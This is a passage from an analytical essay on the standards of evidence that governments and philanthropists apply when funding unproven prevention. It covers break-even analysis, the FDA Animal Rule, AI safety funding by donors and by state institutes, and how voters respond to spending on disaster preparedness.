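Break-even analysis lets an agency justify a rule when it can't estimate the benefit. The agency works out how large the benefit must be to cover the cost, then asks whether a benefit that large is plausible. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) recommends the method in Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing regulations. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that a revised Circular applied to new proposals from March 2024 until February 2025, when OMB rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 version.

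The Department of Homeland Security used break-even analysis in 2007, when it proposed stricter standards for driver's licences under the REAL ID Act, partly to make it harder for terrorists to board planes with false papers. The department estimated that the rule would cost about $23 billion over ten years, or $2.3 billion a year. It estimated that an attack like that of September 11 would cause about $64 billion in immediate losses, or $375 billion with the longer-run effects. The rule would therefore break even if it lowered the annual chance of such an attack by 3.6 percentage points, counting only immediate losses, or by 0.6 points, counting longer-run effects as well.

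A cut of 3.6 points is possible only if such attacks would otherwise happen at least once every 28 years or so. The lower figure is less demanding, but the licences would still have to reduce, for example, a one-in-100 chance each year to one in 250. The calculation shows how effective the licences would need to be, but not whether they could be that effective. It works like the break-even probability in the previous section, except that it values the damage in money rather than counting lives. It is useful mainly for rejecting measures whose required effect is absurdly large, because almost any measure can pass when the required effect is small, as it is for any cheap measure against an enormous disaster.

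The FDA's Animal Rule, which it used for the smallpox drug mentioned earlier, is more demanding about the remedy. Since the rule took effect in 2002, a manufacturer that relies on animal evidence has normally had to meet four conditions:

- scientists understand reasonably well how the disease or poison causes harm and how the product prevents it;
- the product works in more than one animal species, or in one whose response is known to predict the human response well;
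- the animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, usually survival;
- the data are good enough to choose an effective human dose.

The manufacturer must still test the product's safety in people and, if an emergency ever makes it possible, study its effects in patients. The rule replaces a human trial with the next best test of whether the product works, whereas the REAL ID calculation showed only how well the licences would have to work.

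Several of these decisions were provisional. The EU described its antibiotic ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. In the benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that OSHA could require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and lower the limit if those workers fell ill. Officials can act early and collect evidence afterwards if the harm is common enough to measure. Workers' blood tests could reveal a mistake in a benzene limit within years, whereas a pandemic stockpile may sit unused for decades without anyone learning whether it would have worked.

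### Proof of the danger and proof of the remedy

The courts examined the evidence of danger closely, and had much less to say about the evidence that a measure would work.

| Case | What the authorities needed on the danger | What they needed on the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl* (lead) | A significant risk, with a rational basis in the evidence | Before an outright ban, a finding that any replacement would be less dangerous |
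| Benzene | A significant risk, shown to be more likely than not | That a change in working practices could reduce the risk |
| *Pfizer* (antibiotics) | A risk supported by the best available science, though not proved | That the ban was not manifestly inappropriate |
| *Öneryıldız* (rubbish tip) | A real and immediate risk that they knew or should have known about | Appropriate steps, which the state could largely choose |

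This was reasonable in the lead case because cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, so removing lead from gasoline would clearly remove most of it from the air. Once the agency had shown that the lead was dangerous, it had little left to prove about the remedy. The same is broadly true of benzene in a factory or an antibiotic in animal feed, because the remedy is to remove the harmful substance.

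A vaccine reserve or a research programme is different because it adds something new that may fail. *Ethyl* was a decision about evidence of harm, so citing it in support of such spending does not make up for a lack of evidence about benefit.

Officials have sometimes refused to act because they had too little evidence that the remedy would work. A Justice Department brief describes how the Secretary of Labor applied the benzene test to cottonseed oil mills. The medical experts all agreed that the dust had some biological effect and recommended medical checks for the workers. The Secretary still found too little evidence that the dust posed a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce.

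When the remedy could itself hurt people, the duty to protect raises the standard of proof. Since 1962, Congress has required drug makers to show that their products work. It acted after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. The proof normally comes from trials, with an exception under the Animal Rule when a trial is impossible. Officials' duty to protect patients is at least as strong when they insist on a trial as when they make that exception. Whether a trial is feasible therefore predicts the government's standard much better than whether a duty exists.

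The duty does restrict which problems a government can choose to work on. A health minister who is responsible for pandemics cannot switch to malaria in Congo because the evidence is better there, and has to use the best evidence available about pandemics. A donor can set a standard of evidence first and then look for problems where programmes meet it. A minister and a donor with identical views about trials could therefore spend their money very differently, because only the donor is free to choose another problem.

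If the duty to citizens matters, governments should act on weaker evidence to protect their own citizens than to protect foreigners. Britain stocks an unproven bird-flu vaccine for its own population, while its aid money helps to pay for malaria nets that have been through many trials. But malaria is common and pandemics are rare, so the difference in evidence could reflect either the duty to citizens or the rarity of the danger. In the 1990s the United States paid to dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union without any trial. Those weapons had been aimed at Americans, so the example fits duty to citizens and self-interest equally well. A better test would compare how one government handles the same rare danger when it threatens its own people and when it threatens only foreigners.

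### How much a duty obliges a government to spend

A state can fully accept a duty to protect people and still spend very little on it. OSHA's benzene rule exempted petrol stations, where about 795,000 people worked with fuel containing up to 2% benzene. That was more than twenty times the number of workers whose exposure the rule would have reduced, even though the agency's policy was that no exposure to such a substance was safe. Congress passed the REAL ID Act in 2005 to protect Americans from terrorism, but airports only began to enforce it in May 2025. Chevalier estimates that asteroid defence also gets far less money than the official value of a life would justify.

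Governments with a stronger legal duty to protect people don't consistently spend more on protection either. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. European states have a duty to protect life that their residents can enforce in court, yet for decades most of them have spent a much smaller share of their national income on defence than the United States. Countries on both sides of the Atlantic built civil defences against nuclear attack during the Cold War and largely abandoned them afterwards, even though nuclear weapons remained.

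Courts have little influence on this kind of spending because few people can bring a case. A company can challenge the evidence for a rule that imposes costs on it, but American taxpayers generally cannot sue over a stockpile they consider a waste of money. Robinson makes a related point about economic analysis in *Guidance is not enough*, noting that regulations meet resistance from those who bear the costs, whereas the costs of direct federal spending are less visible. Circular A-4 covers only regulation, while Circular A-94 covers spending. Robinson notes that OMB had not rescinded the 2023 revision of A-94, even though it closely resembled the version of A-4 that OMB had withdrawn.

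A government may face less scrutiny when it buys a remedy than when it orders a company to stop doing something harmful. This difference depends on who has to pay and whether they can object, not on a duty to protect. It would help to explain why unproven prevention gets money.

The duty to protect explains why governments took their first steps on AI better than it explains how much they spent. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, acting on expert warnings without waiting for a disaster. Much of the institute's work was testing AI models to find out how dangerous they were. Read cautiously, these cases support that kind of work when a danger is credible but poorly understood, but none of them implies how large the institute's budget should be.

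### Whether a donor can have a similar duty

Donors have no comparable legal duty. English and American law do not generally require a bystander to rescue a stranger, and a foundation's trustees must pursue its charitable purposes rather than protect any particular population.

Many philosophers believe that rich people have a moral duty to help, but this duty differs from the state's. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that people who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable importance ought to do so. Distance and nationality make no difference to this duty, so donors who accept it have reason to compare all the ways they could help. If $5,000 will save a child from malaria, a donor who spends it on a less promising pandemic project has done less than he could for someone with an equal claim to his help. A minister has a duty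 to particular people, and he can't fulfil it by saving a larger number of strangers.

Donors can acquire a narrower duty through their own conduct. If a foundation persuades a country to rely on its disease-monitoring network, it takes on some responsibility not to withdraw suddenly. Someone who made a fortune from a dangerous technology has a stronger reason to help control it than someone who made the same fortune from furniture. The judges in *Öneryıldız* relied on a similar idea. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, they held that the state's duty applied particularly to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. Either donor would have grounds to keep funding work on a problem even when trials were impossible.

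GiveWell's duties, by contrast, give it reason to ask for more proof. It directs other people's money, and many donors give through it because it has promised them strong evidence. If it moved their gifts for malaria nets into speculative prevention without asking, it would break that promise, even if the expected value were higher. It can avoid the conflict by keeping separate funds, as it does for deworming, so that donors choose how much uncertainty to accept.

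## If prevention is a public good, who should fund the unproven work?

Private donors were funding work on AI risk, without asking for trials, about two decades before any government set up a body for it. This counts against the view that prevention is a public good and therefore a job for governments.

### Why gifts fall short

Because a public good benefits people whether or not they pay, each person can gain by letting others pay, which economists call free-riding.

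Suppose that spending $1 million on disease monitoring would lower every American's risk of death by one in a billion. The US transport department values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so by that measure the reduction is worth 1.4 cents to each person. Across 330 million people, it is worth about $4.7 million, nearly five times the cost. But a selfish billionaire who paid the whole $1 million would get only 1.4 cents' worth of protection for himself.

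The economist Paul Samuelson's general rule, from 1954, is that spending on a public good should rise until the last dollar brings a dollar of benefit across everyone combined. People who consider only their own benefit stop much earlier, when the next dollar would bring each of them less than a dollar, and in the monitoring example this means they spend nothing.

If the government instead raises the $1 million through a tax spread evenly, each American pays 0.3 cents and gets 1.4 cents' worth of protection. Someone who would refuse to donate can sensibly vote for the tax, because everyone else has to pay it too. But the government still has to find out whether the monitoring works. If the monitoring lowered the risk by only one in ten billion, everyone would have to pay 0.3 cents for 0.14 cents' worth of protection.

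Donors who fund malaria nets already spend money on strangers, so free-riding is a poor description of them. A donor who counts everyone's safety would count all 330 million benefits in the example, just as an official would. He might still refuse to pay because he expects the government to pay anyway, or because nets would save more lives for the same money. In both cases he is trying to do the most good he can rather than save his own money.

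But even generous donors can't pay for everything. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025 (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). At that rate, it would need almost 400 years to pay for the $400 billion package that Shulman and Thornley proposed for a single decade.

### Countries that wait for one another

No government can tax the whole world, so countries can free-ride on each other as people do. In 1966, the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this in NATO. The largest members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than the small ones, which could count on American protection whatever they spent. This may be why European states spent so little on defence despite their stronger legal duty to protect life.

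Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) explains that a country's temptation to wait for others depends on how countries' efforts combine. One country can find and deflect an asteroid for everyone, and the United States has paid for most of the search without waiting for others. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country, because a single remaining outbreak could have spread the disease again. Work on AI risk involves both kinds of problem. If researchers in one country found a dependable way to make AI models safe, they could share it with the world. But preventing the release of a dangerous model requires the cooperation of every country able to build one, however much any one of them spends.

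Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in Australia's Treasury, argued in May 2026 that governments spend too little on preventing human extinction. He made the argument in the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh called the survival of the species a global public good and said each government has reason to hope that others will pay for safer laboratories, better disease monitoring and stronger AI safeguards.

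Most of the people who would benefit are not yet born, so they cannot yet vote, pay or sue. Leigh thinks economists make this worse when they discount future lives as they discount future income. At a discount rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. A government can at least borrow to fund prevention, so that future people pay part of the cost of their own protection.

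In Leigh's model, the chance of extinction rises with the world's stock of dangerous capability and falls with its capacity for defence. A company can sell a more powerful AI model, but much of the benefit of a new safeguard goes to its rivals and to later generations. Investors therefore put too much money into capability and too little into defence. On this account, government funding for safety research partly offsets a danger created by private investment.

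Leigh's evidence is very different from a trial. He points out that about one house in 300 catches fire each year, so a city can work out how many firefighters it needs, but nobody has such a record for extinction. He cites a count of 33 biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. An official who relied on that record alone would spend very little. Leigh argues that AI and cheaper gene synthesis are removing the practical obstacles that made those attacks fail. He also believes uncertainty justifies more prevention, because nobody could learn from an extinction and try again.

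That last argument is about the danger and doesn't show which remedy to choose. Leigh lists many, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater and testing AI models before release.

Leigh is also one of the best-known advocates of randomized trials in any government. He wrote *Randomistas* (2018), a popular history of them, and championed the Australian Centre for Evaluation, a Treasury unit set up in 2023 to run trials of public programmes. He did not explain in the lecture how the two positions fit together, but they are compatible if he wants trials where they are possible and accepts models and expert judgement where they are not. If so, the same minister applies different standards because the problems differ.

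### Why donors might take more risks than governments

Several scholars have argued that private giving is especially suited to work that governments won't fund. The economist Burton Weisbrod proposed in 1975 that a government provides about as much of a public good as the typical voter wants, and that people who want more pay for it through non-profits. On this theory, if only a small minority worried about AI, that minority would pay first, and the state would follow when the worry spread.

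Kenneth Prewitt, a political scientist and former vice-president of the Rockefeller Foundation, stressed the independence of foundations, which have neither customers nor voters to satisfy. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, sees this independence as a problem for democracy because a foundation lets a rich person, whom the public cannot vote out, spend tax-favoured money on public purposes. In *Just Giving* (2018), Reich argues that foundations can justify this privilege by funding risky, long-term experiments, so that voters and officials can later adopt the ideas that succeed.

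If they are right, the donors who insist on trials have the roles reversed, since GiveWell waits for evidence that an idea works while governments buy untested vaccine. GiveWell's promise to its donors is a reasonable excuse for its caution, but trustees of a foundation with its own endowment have made no such promise. Reich's argument is also about what foundations ought to do, so the caution of some doesn't refute it.

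His argument requires experiments with visible results. Officials can adopt a new kind of school once pupils have done well in it. It is less clear what they would adopt after a foundation has spent ten years reducing the chance of a catastrophe that might not have happened anyway.

### The case for hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* presents the argument from a donor's point of view. It compares two imaginary grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so Coefficient regards them as equally good.

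Coefficient thinks risky grants will often be the better ones, for several reasons. It believes that some of philanthropy's greatest successes were unlikely bets, and that donors can make such bets because they don't have to justify themselves to voters or shareholders. Venture capitalists also make most of their money from a few of the new companies they invest in. And an idea with strong evidence and obvious appeal has probably found funding already.

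Malaria nets are an exception to that last point, because good evidence doesn't guarantee money when the people who benefit are poor. Despite all the trials of nets, GiveWell estimates that about half of the nets in its Congolese grant would not have reached people without the grant.

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, published the original version of its argument in 2016. It was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure, and it listed "require a strong evidence base" among the things it would not do. In the current, more cautious version, Coefficient warns that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose the safer grant even when the risky one has the higher estimated value.

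Coefficient's three historical examples are the Green Revolution, the contraceptive pill and the polio vaccine:

- The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on more productive crops, which many people credit with saving a billion lives.
- Katharine McCormick, an heiress, funded the early research on the pill when most of the medical establishment wanted nothing to do with it.
- The March of Dimes, an American charity, backed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine despite the doubts of many scientists.

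All three were gambles when donors funded the early work, but researchers could test the results soon afterwards. Plant breeders compared wheat varieties in field plots within a few seasons. Doctors began large trials of the pill in Puerto Rico in 1956. The March of Dimes also paid for the 1954 trial of Salk's vaccine, which involved about 1.8 million children, hundreds of thousands of whom were randomly assigned to receive the vaccine or a placebo. A donor who funds work to prevent an AI catastrophe may never get a comparable test of whether the work made the catastrophe less likely.

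The polio case is also a counterexample to free-rider theory. The March of Dimes raised much of its money in small gifts from millions of people, even though a vaccine would protect families that gave nothing. Polio paralysed children in American towns nearly every summer, so donors could easily picture what they were paying to prevent.

Coefficient reports successes of its own. In 2017 it began funding David Baker's laboratory, which was using machine learning to design proteins, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also paid for campaigns that won promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens.

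Coefficient admits to failures too. Its grants for gene drives, which would spread a genetic change through wild mosquitoes to stop them carrying malaria, have advanced the science but saved no lives so far. After Covid-19 it paid advocates to press for more government spending on pandemic preparedness, a public good that governments should fund according to the textbook, but most of the proposed money never came.

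### What famous successes can prove

Most failed bets are left out of the history books, so we can't tell from three famous successes whether there were 30 attempts or 300. Coefficient's hypothetical risky grant would prevent a death for every $2,000 if its chance of success were 10%, but if the chance were 1%, each death prevented would cost $20,000, about twice the most that GiveWell will pay.

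Open Philanthropy raised this problem in a footnote to the 2016 essay. It answered that the examples did not come from a huge number of candidates, since each philanthropist would probably have been on a short list of prominent donors interested in the issue. This addresses the worry that someone searched through thousands of donors for a few lucky ones, but it doesn't show how many failed projects the same donors paid for. One example has also changed since 2016, when the essay used the conservative legal movement in America instead of polio. Open Philanthropy said then that it was judging the size of the effect, not whether the effect was good.

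The better defence is that the successes were enormous. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves only 1% of the credit for saving a billion people, that is still 10 million lives. Saving that many at GiveWell's threshold would cost $100 billion, far more than any foundation of the time had to spend. One such success could justify the money spent on a very large number of failures. This is a strong argument that philanthropy as a whole should take some big risks, but a grantmaker can't use it to judge whether a particular proposal is a good one.

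### What Coefficient uses instead of trials

Coefficient Giving chooses among unproven proposals by first asking whether the problem is important, whether other funders have neglected it and whether there is a plausible way to make progress. It wants a clear strategy and a definition of success, and prefers people with strong records. Its specialists spend years getting to know a field. They consider the best and worst plausible outcomes of a grant, forecast its chances of success and later check those forecasts against the results.

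These methods can provide good evidence about whether a team will do what it promises, but much weaker evidence that the work will reduce the risk. A grantmaker can forecast that a laboratory will publish a new method for detecting deception in AI models and find out within two years whether she was right, but she can't score a forecast that the method will lower the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4.9%.

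Judgement also depends on who is judging. In his 2016 essay, the GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that he shared a house with people who had similar interests, and that excluding friends as advisers or applicants would mean losing some of the views he valued most. Open Philanthropy had safeguards, such as disclosing relationships to decision-makers and seeking out opposing arguments. Even so, friends who share a mistaken assumption can all recommend the same bad grant. A trial offers some protection against that because its results come from people with no ties to the funder, such as villagers in a bed net trial.

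Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell before he wrote an essay arguing for hits-based giving, whose principles he describes as very different from GiveWell's. He designed a strict evidence bar for GiveWell and a loose one for another philanthropic organisation.

### Who paid first for work on AI risk

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, originally to speed up the development of highly capable AI. By 2005 its staff had come to believe that such an AI could wipe out humanity, and they turned to preventing that. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field's early money to a small group of private donors and name the investor Peter Thiel as the institute's lead donor.

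Governments began funding this work much later. Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe. Governments had already paid for related research. In 2017, for example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a programme to make AI decisions easier to explain, though its purpose was not to prevent a catastrophe.

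The order of funding fits Weisbrod's theory well. A worried minority paid first, and the British government followed after ChatGPT had made AI a public issue. The change in the amounts is harder to reconcile with the theory of public goods.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. For other donors, the best guide is the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which compiles public information and best guesses. It puts Coefficient's 2025 figure at $400 million, based on grants from two of Coefficient's funds.

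Britain's science department, DSIT, planned to spend £66 million on the British institute in the year to March 2026 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) notes that this was part of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research.

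| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | More than $1 billion (expected) |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million (expected) |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million (expected) |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million (expected) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million (expected) |
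| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million (expected) |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million (about $89 million) | £60 million (about $80 million), before new money |
| US CAISI | $10 million | $10 million |

The donors in the table gave roughly five times as much as the two government bodies spent in 2025, and may give nearly twenty times as much in 2026. These ratios are rough because some donors pass money to one another, which the bulletin may count twice, and because its estimate for Longview doubles what Longview reported for half a year. The table also leaves out other public spending, such as work by intelligence agencies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is not a disinterested donor.

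HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) has since announced an additional £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) for the institute. Even if the institute spent it all in one year, the donors would still outspend it about seven to one. The same package included £165 million to use AI against biological threats and strengthen defences against disease.

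In the United States, NIST has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

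Free-riding between countries doesn't explain these budgets either. If it did, the United States would spend more than Britain, because it has about five times the population and most of the leading AI companies, and so has more to gain from preventing a catastrophe. But Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI.

Governments outspend donors on older dangers. America's national stockpile of medical supplies received about $980 million in fiscal 2024, while Coefficient Giving gave $30 million that year to its whole biosecurity programme. Governments may come to outspend donors on AI risks too, as the danger becomes more familiar. They can raise such sums through taxes, but legislators still have to decide to do so.

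### Who asked for more proof

Neither side asked for trials before paying for AI risk work. Coefficient's reasons for spending faster in 2026 were rapid progress in AI, the growing revenue of AI companies, experts' shorter timelines and the personal experience of the head of its AI grantmaking. These are reasons to think the danger may be close, but they provide little evidence about whether the grants will reduce it.

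Coefficient also approves grants more quickly than it used to. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient agreed to give the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million for an institute on AI safety 12 days after their first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at Britain's institute. The grant is about twice that institute's planned budget for the year.

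Congress has been slower. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, told a hearing in July that the centre would probably need closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported. He had offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment.

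On AI, then, the largest private donor has accepted weaker evidence than Congress has and acted on it much faster. If donors demanded stronger proof because prevention is a public good, we would expect them to have demanded it here too. Coefficient and GiveWell both give to help strangers, and neither can tax anyone, but only GiveWell starts with evidence from trials.

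## Does answering to voters lower or raise the bar?

Elections seem to raise the bar in quiet years, when politicians underfund prevention that works, and lower it after a frightening disaster, when they may pay for measures that nobody has tested.

Each effect has a theory behind it. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame than about winning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. A minister who fears being asked why he did nothing will buy protection on weak evidence. The opposite prediction is that a politician who wants to be re-elected will spend the money on something voters can see. If a levee holds, nobody sees the flood it prevented, so voters have nothing to thank the government for.

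President Gerald Ford's response to swine flu fits the first theory. In February 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic but couldn't estimate the odds. Ford, who faced an election that November, announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress voted $135 million for it. More than 40 million people got the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Politicians who act early to avoid blame for a disaster can still be blamed for harm linked to their response.

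### What voters reward at the polls

The best-known test of the second theory is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the economist Andrew Healy and the political scientist Neil Malhotra. They combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and votes for nearly all of America's 3,141 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual politics or exposure to storms would not distort the result, and they allowed for national swings.

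Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a head, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes, had no detectable effect on votes. Federal spending reflected these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief from 1985 to 2004, about 16 times the $195 million a year spent on preparedness.

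Preparedness apparently gave much better value for money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The estimate comes from comparing counties rather than from a trial, and the statistical margin of error alone puts the $7 anywhere between about $1.60 and $13. Even the bottom of that range covers the cost. Preparedness attracted very little money despite this reasonable evidence that it worked.

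Healy and Malhotra also examined why voters don't reward preparedness spending. Voters ignored projects regardless of their size or whether they were finished within one presidential term. Even relief spending won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending pays for shared benefits, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward it if it went directly to individuals. Malhotra later used the same finding in Good Authority to explain why the United States was badly equipped for a pandemic.

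The evidence for the theory of blame is weaker. The president's party lost a few votes where disasters did more damage, but too few to distinguish from chance. Voters may judge the response more than the damage. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the bungled rescue better than the money, although the Iraq war and the financial crisis also hurt the party.

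### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model in which fully rational voters behave in much the same way. These voters know that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. This result follows from the assumption that politicians know their own motives and voters don't.

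In a hypothetical coastal town, an honest mayor who worries about storms might propose a $50 million sea wall, but so might a crooked mayor with a friend in the construction business. It could be decades before a storm tests the wall, so voters may have to judge the mayor before then. If crooked mayors are keener on expensive walls than honest ones, a very expensive wall is evidence that the mayor is crooked, and voters have reason to remove him. An honest mayor who understands this will propose a smaller wall than the town needs.

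If voters reason this way, governments spend less when evidence about the remedy is lacking, the opposite of what their reputation for loose standards would suggest. But a model can show only that such behaviour would be rational, not that voters behave this way.

### What voters say they want

The main challenge to the 2009 findings comes from surveys. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% said the government should put prevention first, and 20% said relief. Even most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government preferred prevention. Respondents did not find the risk of corruption a very persuasive reason to prefer relief, which counts against the story of the crooked mayor.

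Gilens and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote for an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Depending on the version, the governor had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, or declined to do so. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

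Voters could want prevention and still fail to reward it, which would reconcile these results with the election data. The survey told people what the governor had spent, but most real voters never find out, because journalists cover the rescue after a flood and rarely the drainage work before it. As Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) explains, Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters wanted from how they voted rather than by asking them.

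Survey respondents can make themselves look better than they are, so Gilens and colleagues looked at votes on real money. They found 11 referendums since 1990 that state legislatures had put on general-election ballots and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislature-referred general-election referendums on all subjects. With so few cases, the difference amounts to less than one referendum, and campaigners may have picked favourable moments, often just after a disaster. Still, the votes show that Americans will pay for prevention when asked directly.

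Covid-19 might have produced the enthusiasm for prevention in 2021. By 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the drop in support for spending more on relief, but people still preferred prevention to relief.

Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that legislators tend to think voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. In another experiment that Gilens and colleagues describe, Mullin and Hansen (2022) told randomly chosen local politicians that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those politicians became more willing to support repairs, even if that meant a substantial tax rise. Because they were chosen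 at random, this is unusually direct evidence that publicity can make officials more willing to spend.

### Probability neglect

Publicity works partly because, when a possible disaster arouses strong feelings, people react to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. It differs from the better-known tendency to overestimate risks that come easily to mind, because someone who neglects probability may know the correct odds and still not use them.

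*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) relies heavily on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. To avoid losing the money, the median person would pay $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, and the $18 is close to the expected loss. To avoid the shock, the median person would pay $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents.

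Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of two risks and either a plain description of the cancer or a gruesome one. The average answers were:

| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

A tenfold larger risk should be worth about ten times as much, but the students' average payment rose by a factor of 2.7 with the plain description and 1.8 with the gruesome one. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that emotion makes people neglect probability more. It is better evidence that people are insensitive to small probabilities in general. The students' answers imply a price of $71 million per expected cancer when the risk is one in a million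 and $19 million when it is one in 100,000, so a government that copied their preferences would pay the most per victim to prevent the least likely dangers.

All these answers were about hypothetical payments, and Sunstein accepts that people may consider the odds more carefully when the costs are real. But people are not much more consistent when they buy real insurance. Those on flood plains are far less likely to insure if there has been no recent flood. The share of households with earthquake cover rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines as memories fade. Sunstein also reports experiments in which people treated risks below some threshold as zero, but offered far more than the expected loss to insure against risks above it.

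### Before and after a disaster

That threshold lets us combine the two predictions. In quiet years a rare danger falls below it, voters don't ask about preparations, and politicians gain nothing by making them. A disaster pushes the danger above the threshold, and voters then want action whatever the odds of a repeat. Politicians start to fear blame and fund preparations in response to public attention, whereas a donor such as GiveWell would look for evidence that the preparations work. The money goes elsewhere once the public's attention shifts.

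The US federal government set up the Hospital Preparedness Program after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, to help hospitals get ready for mass casualties and epidemics. Its annual budget fell from about $515 million in the mid-2000s to about $255 million by fiscal 2014. In September 2014 a Dallas hospital sent home a man who turned out to have Ebola. He later died, and two of the hospital's nurses caught the virus. That December Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola, at home and abroad, but the program's regular budget stayed at about $255 million. By April 2016 the White House was moving more than $500 million of the Ebola money to fight Zika, because Congress had not yet agreed on new funds.

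Attention could explain the pattern in spending, but it is not the only possible cause. Congress capped spending across the government from 2011, and hospitals that have bought protective equipment don't need to buy all of it again the next year. Some of the emergency spending also produced better evidence than existed before, because American agencies ran randomized trials of Ebola vaccines in Liberia and Sierra Leone.

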